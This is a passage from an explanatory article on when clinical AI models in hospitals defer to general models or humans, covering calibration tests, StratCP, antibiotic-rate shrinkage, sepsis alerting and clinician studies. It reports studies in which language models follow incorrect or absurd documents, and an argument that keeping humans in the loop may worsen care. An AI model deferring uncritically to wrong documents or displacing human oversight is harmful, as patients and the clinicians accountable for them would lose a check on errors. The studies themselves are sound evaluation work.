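With 147 correct out of 150, *p* is 0.98 and the bound is (0.9800 + 0.0090 − 0.0209)/1.0180, or about 95.1%, so the agent passes. With 146 correct, the bound is (0.9733 + 0.0090 − 0.0234)/1.0180, or about 94.2%, and it fails. The agent can therefore make at most three errors in 150 and still pass.

If the true accuracy were exactly 95%, the agent would have about a 5% chance of making three or fewer errors. But the test also rejects many good agents, since one with a true accuracy of 98% would make more than three errors about a third of the time.

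The result determines which of three tiers the hospital uses:

1. **Single run.** If the evidence score passes, the agent consults each patient once. The hospital accepts diagnoses that score above the threshold and sends the rest to a clinician.
2. **Five-run agreement.** If the first test fails, the hospital repeats it with five runs per case, ranking cases by agreement and using the consensus diagnosis. Where patients are waiting for an immediate answer, it skips this tier because of the delay.
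3. **Full deferral.** If neither test passes, a clinician reviews every case.

The researchers simulated this procedure by randomly splitting each set of cases into calibration and test sets 200 times. For the common acute conditions, the single run passed in 98% of splits. For abdominal pain, it passed in only 17.5%, and most of the other splits moved on to five-run agreement. In only 3.5% of the abdominal-pain splits was an agent approved that then fell below 95% on the test cases.

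The cross-specialty agent failed in every split, even after the team lowered the target to 90%. The liver model led to full deferral in at least 98.5% of splits when it lacked either imaging or the radiologists' conclusions.

With full liver records, the simulation still deferred every case in 72% of splits, despite 98.90% accuracy in the top half. This result reflects the sample size more than the model. Each calibration set had only 120 patients, so the hospital would accept 60, and a single error among them lowers the bound to 92.9%. Even with no errors, passing the test requires at least 52 accepted cases.

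A target of 98% would be much harder to meet. With 150 accepted cases, only a perfect record would be enough, and the simulations ended in full deferral 85.5% of the time for common acute conditions and 88.5% of the time for abdominal pain.

The test works only if the hospital decides in advance what share of cases to accept. If it tries many thresholds and keeps the one that accepts the most cases, it is likely to choose one that succeeded by luck. Qiu and colleagues found that thresholds chosen this way often failed on the test cases. Moving to the second tier gives an agent another chance to pass by luck, so the chance of wrongly approving a tier can reach 10% unless the hospital makes each test stricter.

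All of this was retrospective. The 200 splits reused the same patients, so they show how the procedure behaves on these cases and are not 200 separate trials. The abdominal-pain cases came from the same Boston hospital as the cases of common acute conditions, and some of the records overlapped.

### StratCP

StratCP addresses the same problem by limiting errors among the patients for whom the hospital acts on the model's answer. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* describes StratCP as a layer added to an existing medical model without retraining the model.

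Ordinary conformal prediction doesn't provide this protection. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 patients a set of possible answers, "mutation", "no mutation" or both, and 95% of the sets contain the truth. If 900 sets list both answers, those sets are automatically correct. All 50 misses are then among the 100 patients with a single answer, so half of the answers a doctor would act on are wrong.

Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, found a similar problem in a search for HIV drugs where only 3% of the candidate molecules were active. With conformal sets that were right 90% of the time, about 80% of the molecules marked as active were inactive. They addressed this by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of errors among the selected cases.

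StratCP applies this to patients. It needs calibration patients with known diagnoses from the hospital where it will be used. For each new patient, it calculates a p-value that is small if the model rarely gives such a high score when it is wrong. In a simple version, if there are 999 calibration patients and 11 of those without a particular mutation scored at least as high for it as the new patient, the new patient's p-value is (11 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.012. A small p-value here is a reason to act on the model's prediction, although it was a reason to defer in the conformal test for outside patients.

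The method then uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to choose a cut-off for a whole group of patients. With 100 patients and a 5% limit, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is at most 0.05 × its rank/100. If that is the 40th, its p-value is at most 0.02, and the hospital acts on the first 40 answers. A cut-off of 0.02 should let through about 2 wrong answers in 100 patients, which is 5% of the 40 acted on.

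Patients who miss the cut-off get a set of possible diagnoses. These patients are harder to diagnose than average, so StratCP calibrates their sets only on earlier patients whom it would also have deferred. With a 95% target, the set should contain the correct diagnosis for 95% of the deferred patients. The next doctor therefore gets a short list to investigate rather than just a refusal.

The developers tested StratCP on models that read images of the retina and of brain-tumor tissue, with an error limit of 5%. One task was to identify tumors with a mutation in the *IDH* gene, which helps determine the type of tumor. Of the patients StratCP selected as having the mutation, 4.6% did not have it, compared with 9.6% under ordinary conformal prediction when doctors acted on every single-answer set. In a test with 39 eye conditions, both methods kept errors below 5%, but StratCP selected more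 patients, an average of 119.2 compared with 97.5.

For some brain tumors, acting on the tissue image alone could avoid further molecular tests. In *From predictions to error-controlled decisions*, Jin, Moon and Zitnik estimate that this would save $1,650 and 8.7 laboratory days per case for one common type, but they have not yet tested it in a prospective trial. A companion paper, also called *Act or Defer*, applies StratCP to predictions from health records, including length of stay and new diagnoses. These tasks are closer to what hospitals' local models do, and StratCP kept false discoveries within the limit there too.

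### What each guarantee promises

A hospital can use the West China test to check whether one fixed rule is trustworthy. If the accepted diagnoses are really less than 95% accurate, the first tier has only about a 5% chance of passing. Once it passes, the hospital can apply the threshold to each patient on arrival. But the test covers only one share of cases at a time, so if the top half fails, the hospital accepts no diagnoses, even if the top fifth would have been accurate enough.

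StratCP adjusts how many patients it selects, so it could still act on that fifth. But it limits the error rate only on average over many groups of patients, so any one group can have more errors. A group in which it selects nobody counts as having no errors. If that happened half the time, 10% of the selected patients in the other groups could be wrong and the false discovery rate would still be 5%. This matters most when a hospital processes a few patients at a time.

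Both guarantees also depend on calibration cases that resemble future ones. *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values* (2025) states this condition as exchangeability for the method behind StratCP, the same assumption as in the conformal test for outside patients. Qiu and colleagues showed the effect of a mismatch by changing the mix of liver cancers. The rarer type usually makes up 10–15% of cases. When its share rose to 20% or more, accuracy in the accepted half fell close to 95% or below it. A hospital that had passed the test with the usual mix would still have its approval, and would learn of the problem only by checking later diagnoses.

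Overall accuracy can also hide failures on a rare disease. A model that classified all 1,397 of Mass General Brigham's obstetric patients as well would be right 1,396 times. It would pass the West China test, and its "well" classifications would have a false discovery rate far below 5%, yet it would have missed the only septic patient. The hospital could instead apply the Wilson test to the share of septic patients the model detects. Even if the model detected every one, the hospital would need at least 52 septic patients to show that it detects 95%.

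## Handing the case to a general model

A hospital that doubts its local model's answer for a patient can switch to a general model's answer or blend the two. Switching makes sense when the local model can't handle the case, and blending when the local evidence is relevant but limited, for instance when the hospital has seen only a handful of similar cases.

### Blending thin local evidence with a general rate

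Local evidence can be thin, as with antibiotic resistance. Doctors often have to choose an antibiotic one to three days before the laboratory reports which drugs work. Until then they can consult an antibiogram, a table of how often each drug has worked against each kind of bacterium in their hospital. Suppose four of the eight local samples of a bacterium were resistant to a drug, a rate of 50%, while the general rate is 20%. Eight samples are too few to rely on, but they still carry some information.

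Shrinkage pulls the local rate towards the general one, and pulls harder when there are fewer local cases. The weight on the local rate is:

*w* = *n* / (*n* + *k*)

Here *n* is the number of local cases, and *k* is the number at which local and general rates count equally. With *n* = 8 and *k* = 40, the weight is 8/48, or one sixth, and the estimate is 1/6 × 50% + 5/6 × 20% = 25%. Adding 40 imaginary samples, 8 of them resistant to match the general rate, to the 8 real ones gives the same answer, 12 resistant samples out of 48. If the hospital had 400 samples and still found 50% resistance, the estimate would be about 47%.

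The right *k* depends on how much the true rate varies between hospitals. If the general rate is *m* and the true rates have a standard deviation of *s*, the usual statistical model gives *k* = *m*(1 − *m*)/*s*² − 1. With a general rate of 20%, a *k* of 40 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. If the standard deviation were only 2 points, *k* would be 399 and the eight samples would hardly change the estimate. If it were 12 points, *k* would be about 10 and the estimate would rise to 33%.

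Hospitals mostly use cruder rules. *Development of a multi year pediatric antibiogram in Georgia* cites a guideline that an antibiogram should include only bacteria with at least 30 samples. Smaller children's hospitals may have that many only for the most common bacteria. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *Antimicrobial Stewardship* page suggests pooling results from several hospitals as one remedy.

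Whether a hospital's data can safely be pooled with other hospitals' data depends on the hospital. In *Selecting appropriate empirical antibiotic regimens for paediatric bloodstream infections*, researchers could not tell from either of two hospitals' own data which of five drug regimens was best. Pooled data revealed important differences between the regimens for the first hospital. For the second, the pooled data seemed to disagree with its own, so the researchers judged pooling inappropriate. *Feasibility and Value of Developing a Regional Antibiogram for Community Hospitals* reports that 69% of local rates were within one standard deviation of the regional average and 97% within two. Almost any bell-shaped spread would give similar figures, so they don't show whether the hospitals were close enough for pooling to be safe.

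A hospital can also blend local and general knowledge at the level of the individual patient. In *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) used 7.5 million laboratory results from four US medical centers to predict whether a given drug would work for a given patient. Models trained only at Stanford transferred unevenly. The largest drop shown was for the antibiotic vancomycin in urine infections, where the AUROC fell from 0.838 to 0.738 at a hospital system in North Carolina. The researchers therefore trained models on data from all four centers. Adding the patient's hospital as an input made almost no difference to how well these models ranked patients.

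A pooled model can still give the wrong probabilities in a hospital where resistance is unusually common or rare. The researchers' correction keeps the pooled model's judgment of the patient and replaces only the underlying rate:

logit(*p*_local) = logit(*p*_model) − logit(*π*_train) + logit(*π*_local)

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, *p*_model is the pooled model's probability of resistance, and the two *π* terms are the rates of resistance in the training data and at the local hospital. Suppose 10% of the training samples were resistant and the model gives a patient a 20% risk. Her odds are then 2.25 times the average odds in the training data. At a hospital where 30% of samples are resistant, multiplying the local average odds by 2.25 gives her a risk of 49%.

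To test this, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues trained models on data from three centers and applied them to the fourth. The correction reduced the average gap between predicted and observed rates from 4.4 to 3.3 percentage points. A new hospital would probably gain less, because the correction used the fourth center's true rate of resistance, which a hospital can only estimate. A small hospital could apply shrinkage to its estimate before making the correction.

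The correction assumes that a patient's characteristics mean the same thing everywhere, so it would not help with the pregnant woman described earlier, whose readings mean something different from other patients'. Shrinkage can also go wrong for her if the hospital counts all its encounters as local evidence, even though hardly any involved a septic obstetric patient. Blending requires recommendations that can be averaged, so if one model recommends surgery and the other recommends sending the patient home, the hospital has to choose between them.

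### Switching when the specialist is likely to be wrong

Kondadadi and Ortega's L2D-Clinical, mentioned earlier as evidence that a less accurate general model can still help, makes this choice case by case:

1. A small specialized classifier reads the text and gives each possible answer a probability.
2. Software calculates 18 features. Five describe the classifier's uncertainty, such as the gap between its top two answers. The other 13 describe the text, such as its length and whether it contains phrases like "caused by".
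3. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, turns these features into a probability that the classifier is wrong.
4. If that probability reaches a threshold, the answer of the general model, GPT-5-nano, replaces the classifier's. The researchers set the threshold to give the best combined results on validation data.

The strongest feature was entropy, which is high when the classifier spreads its probability over several answers. Explicit causal wording made deferral less likely because the classifier handled such sentences well. It was weaker on hedged sentences and missed, for example, a remark that a patient's stomach discomfort might be related to a drug, which GPT-5-nano identified as a possible side effect.

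Kondadadi and Ortega tested the system on the side-effect sentences described earlier. They also tested it on classifying treatment outcomes in discharge summaries from the Boston hospital as effective, adverse or neutral. They measured performance by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive answers that are right.

| System | Side effects (500 sentences) | Treatment outcomes (279 cases) |
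|---|---|---|
| Specialized classifier alone | 0.911 | 0.887 |
| GPT-5-nano alone | 0.765 | 0.967 |
| Switch when the classifier's confidence is below 95% | 0.921 | 0.971 |
| L2D-Clinical | 0.928 | 0.980 |

L2D-Clinical deferred 7% of the sentences about side effects and 16.8% of the treatment outcomes. It beat both of its component models on both tasks, but by small margins. On side effects, it got only two more sentences right than the plain confidence threshold did. On treatment outcomes, it made four errors, compared with about nine for GPT-5-nano alone.

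The second task may also overstate the general model's performance. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 supplied the reference answers, and the researchers kept only the 84% of cases where the two agreed, which probably removed many of the hardest ones. GPT-5-nano is also from the same family as GPT-5.2. However, a human expert checked 139 of the labels and agreed with all of them.

A more basic limitation is that the logistic regression estimates only the classifier's chance of error, while Jitkrittum and colleagues' rule also requires GPT-5-nano's chance of error. The threshold partly compensates because it reflects the combined results, but the system still can't distinguish a sentence that only the classifier would get wrong from one that both models would get wrong.

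The researchers did not test L2D-Clinical on an outside population. The training and test cases for each task came from the same collection. The deferral step could fail for patients unlike those in the training data, because it relies mainly on the classifier's uncertainty, which is least reliable for such patients.

### A second reader for uncertain sepsis scores

In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) apply switching to a real local model. Their system, COMPOSER-LLM, adds a language model to COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis model. COMPOSER doesn't use doctors' notes, and its scores near the alert threshold often led to false alarms.

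In the combined system, a score above 0.75 triggers an alert immediately, and a score below 0.5 triggers no alert. For scores in between, the system uses Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight language model, to check the patient's notes. Software asks the model about one sign at a time, such as fever or a positive blood culture, rather than asking for a diagnosis. With each question, it supplies the five most relevant passages from the notes. The model answers three times, and the system uses the majority answer.

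A separate calculator then ranks 19 conditions, namely severe sepsis and 18 others that can resemble it, such as heart failure, influenza and pancreatitis. It uses Bayes' rule, which for each condition *D* gives:

*P*(*D* | signs) ∝ *P*(*D*) × *P*(sign 1 | *D*) × *P*(sign 2 | *D*) × …

Suppose 60% of patients with sepsis have a fever, but only 5% of those with worsening heart failure do. A fever then multiplies the odds of sepsis relative to heart failure by 12. Multiplying the odds for each sign assumes that signs occur independently among patients with the same condition. That is doubtful for signs such as low blood pressure and raised lactate, which often occur together, so the calculator may count much the same evidence twice. The system sends an alert if sepsis is among the five most likely conditions and the language model has found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

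The team first tested the system on past emergency patients, then ran it live in two San Diego emergency departments from May 1, 2024. In the first six weeks, 754 visits met the study's criteria, and 139 of them involved sepsis. COMPOSER alone detected 70.8% of the septic patients, and 25.1% of its alerts were correct. With the language model, the system detected the same share, but 58.2% of its alerts were correct. False alarms fell from 0.034 to 0.0086 per patient-hour, or from about 16 to 4 a day in a 20-bed department. The results on past patients were similar.

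However, the researchers counted successes more generously than failures. An alert for a septic patient counted as correct if sepsis was anywhere in the top five conditions, but an alert for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if sepsis was ranked first. Since the system sends an alert whenever sepsis is in the top five, a nurse would see more false alarms than the study reports. The study also excluded patients whose COMPOSER score never exceeded 0.5, including any who had sepsis, so the true detection rate is probably lower than reported.

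Some of the false alarms may have been useful. Two doctors from the research team reviewed 50 of them and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. No one knows whether the alerts would have changed anyone's treatment, because the team didn't show them to staff.

The researchers also tested a simpler version, in which they asked Mixtral directly whether the patient had sepsis. On past patients, that version detected 34.4% of septic patients, compared with 72.1% for the full system. Mixtral is an old model by late 2026, and a current one might do much better when asked directly. Still, the result shows that a hospital can use a language model to read the notes without relying on its diagnosis.

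The language model may be little help with an unfamiliar patient who gets past COMPOSER's conformal module. If the pregnant woman scored between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model might well identify her pregnancy from her notes. But normal pregnancy is not among the 19 conditions, so the calculator could not use it to explain her readings.

### Letting the general model decide

Generalist–Specialist Collaboration (GSCo), an earlier design for medical images, reverses these roles. The specialist models provide input, and the general model always makes the final diagnosis. He, Nie and colleagues (2024) built GSCo from a general medical model with 40 billion parameters, called MedDr, and ten small image models tuned for each diagnostic task. MedDr receives the image, the small models' diagnoses and the labels of similar past images. This is a form of blending, but MedDr weighs the diagnoses and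 labels itself, without a formula like the one for shrinkage.

The 2024 version did better than every specialist on image collections the researchers called "out-of-domain". The term is misleading because it means only that MedDr had not trained on those collections. The specialists had trained on each one, so the collections were in-domain for them.

SmartX Lab's *Towards generalizable AI in medicine via Generalist–Specialist Collaboration* (2026), which describes the version published in May, includes a better test. The team trained specialists on one collection of skin images and tested them on another. The combined system, GSCo, had an F1 of 0.842, compared with 0.829 for the best specialist and 0.755 for the general model, MedDr, alone. So the combination also worked on unfamiliar images, but it was only slightly better than the best specialist, and the specialists remained well ahead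 of the general model.

A general model that always makes the final decision could also follow bad advice from the specialists. When the researchers made every specialist report "normal" on a set of tissue images, MedDr still recognized 67.6% of the tumors but missed nearly a third. SmartX Lab presents this result as robustness. Other general models may be more easily influenced. He et al. found that an older one, Med-Flamingo, often rephrased or copied the example reports it received.

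A hospital without a good local model might prefer to start with a general one. *ConfTriage* (2026) does this for lung nodules. A language model handled the 76.5% of cases on which it was confident, and a specialist image model handled the rest. This design is meant to reduce the need for specialist training, so it makes less sense for a hospital that has already trained a good model.

### When local knowledge should win

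When local and general knowledge disagree, local knowledge should prevail if the difference reflects something true of that place, such as its resistance rates. At the four centers in the antibiotic study, 54.3% of samples of *Enterococcus faecium*, a gut bacterium, were resistant to vancomycin, compared with about 30% nationally. A doctor who relied on the national figure would overestimate the chance that the drug would work. Two other kinds of resistance were less common at these centers than nationally, so a hospital can't assume that its own bacteria are more resistant than average.

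The drugs a clinic can obtain are another example. In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked a general language model to predict which drugs doctors at two Ugandan hospitals had prescribed for children with epilepsy. The model had information about the drugs, but neurologists who reviewed its reasoning found that its mistakes reflected Western prescribing habits.

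The researchers corrected this without retraining the model. For each visit, the model predicted three possible prescriptions, compared them with the doctor's choice and wrote down a lesson. Lessons that recurred across visits became part of its instructions. The researchers used records from just 50 patients at the first hospital to write these lessons, and another 20 to check them.

For children on a single drug at their first visit, one of the three predictions matched the doctor's choice in 89.7% of cases with the local lessons, compared with 78.4% with instructions written by doctors. At the second hospital, which had supplied no training cases, the lessons raised the figure from 76.7% to 87.3%. A simple statistical model trained on the first hospital's cases fell from 71.3% there to 37.7% at the second. General knowledge combined with local lessons transferred much better than local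 statistics alone. But for children who needed several drugs at their first visit, the lessons made almost no difference at the second hospital.

Agreement with local doctors is a risky target, though. Rajesh and colleagues point out that prescriptions also reflect price and supply, so a model may learn a clinic's constraints along with its expertise. A model that has learned to work around a shortage should stop doing so once the better drug arrives. Other habits are wrong regardless of supply. If a hospital's doctors routinely prescribed antibiotics for viral infections, a model tuned on their prescriptions would do the same, and it would look accurate in any test that compared its prescriptions with theirs. The hospital has to check patients' outcomes to find such errors.

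General guidance can also be wrong. *Position* (2026) argues that clinical guidelines are generic by design and slow to change. In one of its examples, OpenEvidence's guideline-based answer was to raise a diuretic dose that should have been lowered, because it did not account for one drug causing the need for another.

Sometimes it is unclear which source to follow. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that retrieves passages from medical documents. Its developers found 16 cases in which two passages gave conflicting advice. For example, a field reference recommended repeating emergency contraception if the woman vomited within three hours, while the World Health Organization (WHO) said two. The body absorbs a pill at the same speed in Zanzibar as elsewhere, so being local gives the field reference no special authority, although its advice is more cautious.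 In another case, two WHO documents gave different starting points for active labor, so a rule of preferring the WHO would not have resolved the conflict.

The developers leave open whether such a system should prefer the local protocol or the most recent one, show both, or flag the conflict. Showing both seems safest when a nurse has time to read them, but she must then resolve a question the hospital could have settled in advance.

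### Models tend to follow the document

The evidence suggests that a general model will often miss errors in a hospital's local protocol. *ClashEval* (2024) gave models documents that contradicted their earlier answers. GPT-4o followed the document 90% of the time when the document was right and its own answer had been wrong. But it also followed the document 61% of the time when the document was wrong and its own answer had been right. Claude Opus did so 31% of the time.

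*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with real web pages about 81 health questions, such as whether coffee helps with weight loss. GPT-4o was right 77.5% of the time with no page, 97.5% with a correct one and 64.5% with an incorrect one. When it received both, it was right 94.5% of the time with the correct page first and 81.1% with it second. A hospital that puts its own protocol and a national guideline into the same prompt may therefore get a different answer if it swaps their order.

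Medical tuning helped some models resist bad documents, but not all. When given an incorrect page, a medically tuned version of Llama was right 60.8% of the time, compared with 37.8% for the original. A tuned Qwen model did worse than the original, at 41.5% compared with 54.7%.

Models can accept what a document says even when it is absurd. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatment in summaries of real clinical trials with a made-up word, an unrelated drug, an object such as a bowling ball, or a poison such as mustard gas. They asked nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, what the trials showed. The models mostly reported the results as if the treatment were real. Even when told to be skeptical, no model chose "uncertain" much more often than it did for the original trials, and the average increases were all below 13 percentage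 points.

This test is harsh, because a model that summarizes the studies it receives is arguably doing what the user asked. But it resembles a hospital supplying its protocol and asking for an answer based on it. Mo and colleagues also had two smaller models answer from their own knowledge first, then showed them that answer along with the evidence. The models became slightly more uncertain but still tended to follow the evidence.

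The hospital should probably keep the two answers apart. It could ask the general model once with the protocol and once without it, and have software compare the results. If they differ, someone who knows why the protocol exists can decide whether the local rule is justified. Newer models may be better at noticing when a document is wrong, and a hospital can easily test this by planting a few errors in copies of its own protocols.

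### Errors the two models share

A general model can only help with cases that it gets right and the local model gets wrong, and there may be fewer of these than you would expect from the models' separate accuracies. In the side-effect test, the specialized classifier was wrong on 26 of the 500 sentences and GPT-5-nano on 83. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 4. But Kondadadi and Ortega report that a perfect switch, which always chose the right model when the two disagreed, would have been 96.8% accurate, so both models were wrong on 16 sentences.

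That left only 10 errors for deferral to correct, and L2D-Clinical achieved a net gain of five. Both models made most of the remaining errors, so switching between them could not have helped. According to the researchers, these shared failures typically involved rare side effects or complicated interactions between several drugs, the kinds of cases for which a hospital would most want a second opinion.

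Shared errors also make agreement less reassuring. The two models agreed on 423 sentences and were wrong on 16 of them, or 3.8%, compared with about 1% if their errors had been independent. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* proposes sending conflicts between models to a clinician. In this test, the clinician would have read the 77 sentences on which the models disagreed, corrected 10 of the classifier's errors, and not seen the 16 sentences that both models got wrong.

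Consulting several general models may not solve the problem, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often chose the same answer, and that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

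*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

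A local model trained from scratch on hospital records learns from different data than a general model does, so the two probably share fewer errors than two general models would. A local model made by tuning a general one may keep many of the original's mistakes, so deferring to a larger model from the same family could be a poor choice.

### Sending records outside the hospital

Many of the strongest general models run on their developers' computers, so deferring to one means sending patient data outside the hospital. Kondadadi and Ortega note that a US hospital would need either a model on its own premises or a business associate agreement, a contract under which the provider must protect health records. But a hospital that defers 7% of its cases sends out far fewer records than one that uses the general model for everything.

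However, those few records may be unusually sensitive. A system that works as intended defers patients who are unlike the others, and an unusual combination of age, diagnosis and dates can identify someone even without a name. Removing these details would protect the patient, but the general model may need them. Sometimes the hospital can avoid the problem by asking a general medical question, such as what heart rate is normal in late pregnancy, without describing the patient.

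A hospital that runs the general model on its own systems doesn't have to send records to the model's developer. Partly for this reason, the San Diego team chose an open-weight model for COMPOSER-LLM and ran it in the university's own secure cloud. The team needed the model only about ten times a day, so it could switch off the expensive hardware in between. The drawback is a somewhat weaker model, since the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones.

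GSCo lets each hospital train a specialist model on its own records and share only the specialist's weights. This protects the training records, but the general model still needs the new patient's image and information about similar past cases. This data also has to stay inside the hospital unless the general model's operator is allowed to receive it.

A hospital also needs a plan for when it can't reach the outside model or isn't allowed to send it a record. L2D-Clinical would fall back on the specialized classifier, which keeps the system running. But the system defers a case because it predicts that the classifier will probably be wrong, so the case should go to a human instead if the patient is in danger.

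## Handing the case to a human

Deferring to a person takes time, so the person has to contribute something the models can't. For the pregnant woman with the misleading sepsis score, an obstetrician at the bedside can feel whether her abdomen is tender, repeat a blood pressure reading that looks wrong, and ask whether her waters have broken and when. A model that reads only the record can't use these findings until someone enters them.

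A person may also know local facts that nobody has written down, such as which ward is short of nurses tonight. Doctors have the authority to order scans and admissions, which an agent can only recommend unless the hospital has given it that authority.

Most of these advantages disappear if "human review" means a doctor rereading the same chart on a screen. For example, when physicians at NYU Langone predicted readmissions from discharge summaries, the median physician identified fewer of the readmitted patients than the hospital's model did.

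### When the person is less accurate

The worked example of the cost rule gave the human a lower error rate than either model on unfamiliar patients. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that this always holds. They built MIRA, a language-model agent that works inside a simulated hospital record system, and compared it with physicians on 311 emergency cases from the Boston records. Each patient had one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis, pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung. MIRA and the physicians questioned a simulated patient by chat, requested examination findings and tests, and made a diagnosis.

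MIRA was right on 87.8% of the cases, and four board-certified physicians were right on 78.1%. A second group of six physicians, four of them still in training, scored 71.1%.

Part of the gap may come from how much information each side requested. MIRA asked for the examination findings in 97.1% of cases, and the board-certified physicians did so in 87.8%. MIRA also ordered 51.1% of the blood tests on record, while the physicians ordered 28.3%. Doctors usually order blood tests in panels and would be unlikely to skip examining a patient in person, so some of these omissions probably reflect an unfamiliar interface. A referee quoted in the study's *Peer Review File* (2026) objected that the task suited an AI agent better than a human. The referees had seen an earlier version with only the mixed group of six, before the researchers added the board-certified physicians.

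MIRA's score also depended on work people had already done. The examination findings it requested came from the notes of doctors who had examined the real patients, and the simulated patient's answers came from a history a doctor had taken. The same referee pointed out that the researchers had removed patients with ambiguous diagnoses, who are among those a hospital would most want the model to hand to a human.

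When a patient has a common condition and the record already holds everything that matters, a good general model may be both better and quicker than a doctor who reads the same record. A hospital has a much stronger reason to choose a human when someone needs to examine the patient, obtain a missing fact or make a choice that depends on what the patient wants.

Some people would remove the human from many decisions. In a *JAMA* article described in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, the investor Vinod Khosla, the health-technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel argue that AI already outperforms physicians at diagnosing, prescribing and managing chronic disease, and that keeping humans in the loop may eventually make care worse.

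In a commentary reported in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard, accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosis from written records. But they argue that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and patients often differ from those in the trials behind the guidelines, or want something the trials didn't measure. A good doctor will therefore sometimes depart from the textbook answer, and "someone must answer for that deviation."

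MIRA's prescriptions followed guidelines more often than those of the board-certified physicians, by 35 percentage points on average. This measure counts a justified departure from a guideline as a failure. But one of the largest differences was in giving intravenous fluids for pancreatitis, and few patients would have had a personal reason to refuse the fluids, so I suspect many of the physicians' departures were omissions.

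Parsons and Rodman think accountability improves decisions, because a clinician who will have to answer for the result "weighs options differently than a system with nothing to lose." That is plausible, and researchers could check it, but accountability alone doesn't make a decision better, and fear of blame can also push doctors to order needless tests. Parsons and Rodman add that ownership is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision. This matters for deferral because a doctor who receives a case at the last minute and signs off on a recommendation is accountable only formally.

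### What clinicians did when a model deferred

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested what happens after a model hands a decision to a person. They asked 259 clinicians in nine US states, mostly physicians, with some physician assistants and nurse practitioners, to find the cause of acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortage of breath. The three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have any combination of them or none.

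Each clinician read nine cases, drawn from 45 real patients at one academic hospital. Each case included the history, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinician rated the likelihood of each of the three conditions and chose treatments. Clinicians read the first three cases without AI. For the other six, one group saw all the model's predictions, while the other group saw some of them replaced by the message "the model defers to you."

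The model had made 135 predictions, three for each patient, and was right on 75% of them. The researchers hand-picked 28 to withhold, on which its accuracy averaged 10%. The test therefore shows how clinicians respond when a model defers almost exactly when it should, and a real detector would be worse at choosing when to defer. Before starting, clinicians in the deferral group had to confirm that a deferral meant the model might or might not believe the patient had the condition.

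The results for those 28 predictions were:

| | No AI | Mostly wrong predictions shown | Model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Conditions missed, among those present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Conditions wrongly diagnosed, among those absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |

Wrong predictions made the clinicians less accurate, and deferral recovered most of the loss in diagnosis. Physician assistants and nurse practitioners gained the most. Their accuracy fell from 72% to 51% with the wrong predictions and rose to 66% with deferral. Physicians' accuracy fell from 65% to 59% and rose to 63% with deferral.

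But the clinicians made different mistakes after a deferral. They missed 46% of the conditions that were present, compared with 39% without AI, a relative rise of 18%. Missed treatments rose by a relative 35%. Only the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, so the rise in missed conditions could be due to chance.

Jabbour and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Some clinicians may have taken the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, despite the check on their understanding. Others may have focused on the predictions they could still see. If the model predicts that pneumonia is likely and defers on heart failure, pneumonia comes to mind more easily. Deferrals may also have made cases seem harder and led clinicians to reason more slowly and analytically, which some research associates with more diagnostic errors. Clinicians did rate these cases as slightly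 harder, at 1.27 on a four-point scale compared with 1.17 without AI.

The second explanation wouldn't apply to a sepsis model with a single score, because nothing else would remain on the screen. The first would apply, and it is a particular danger with COMPOSER's "indeterminate" result, which could easily be mistaken for a low risk.

The clinicians were also less accurate on these conditions without AI. They were right on 66% of the predictions the model got mostly wrong and 80% of the others. So the cases a model gets wrong may be hard for people too, and a person's average accuracy can overstate how well they will do on deferred cases.

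The clinicians answered an online survey in about 20 minutes and couldn't examine anyone or order another test. The survey therefore measured how well a person reads the chart after a deferral, without most of the other benefits of consulting a person. A doctor who sees the patient might do considerably better.

### CoDoC and the trouble with simulations

Researchers often estimate the benefit of deferral without running such an experiment. An influential early example is CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (2023). CoDoC leaves the diagnostic model unchanged and doesn't need the medical images. It uses the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis from each past case to learn in which score ranges the clinicians did better than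 the model.

Suppose that among past mammograms with a score between 0.4 and 0.5, the clinicians were right on 85% and the model on 70%. Among those with a score below 0.1, the clinicians were right on 96% and the model on 99%. CoDoC would defer new cases in the first range to clinicians and let the model answer in the second. Unlike a plain confidence threshold, this accounts for the clinicians' errors.

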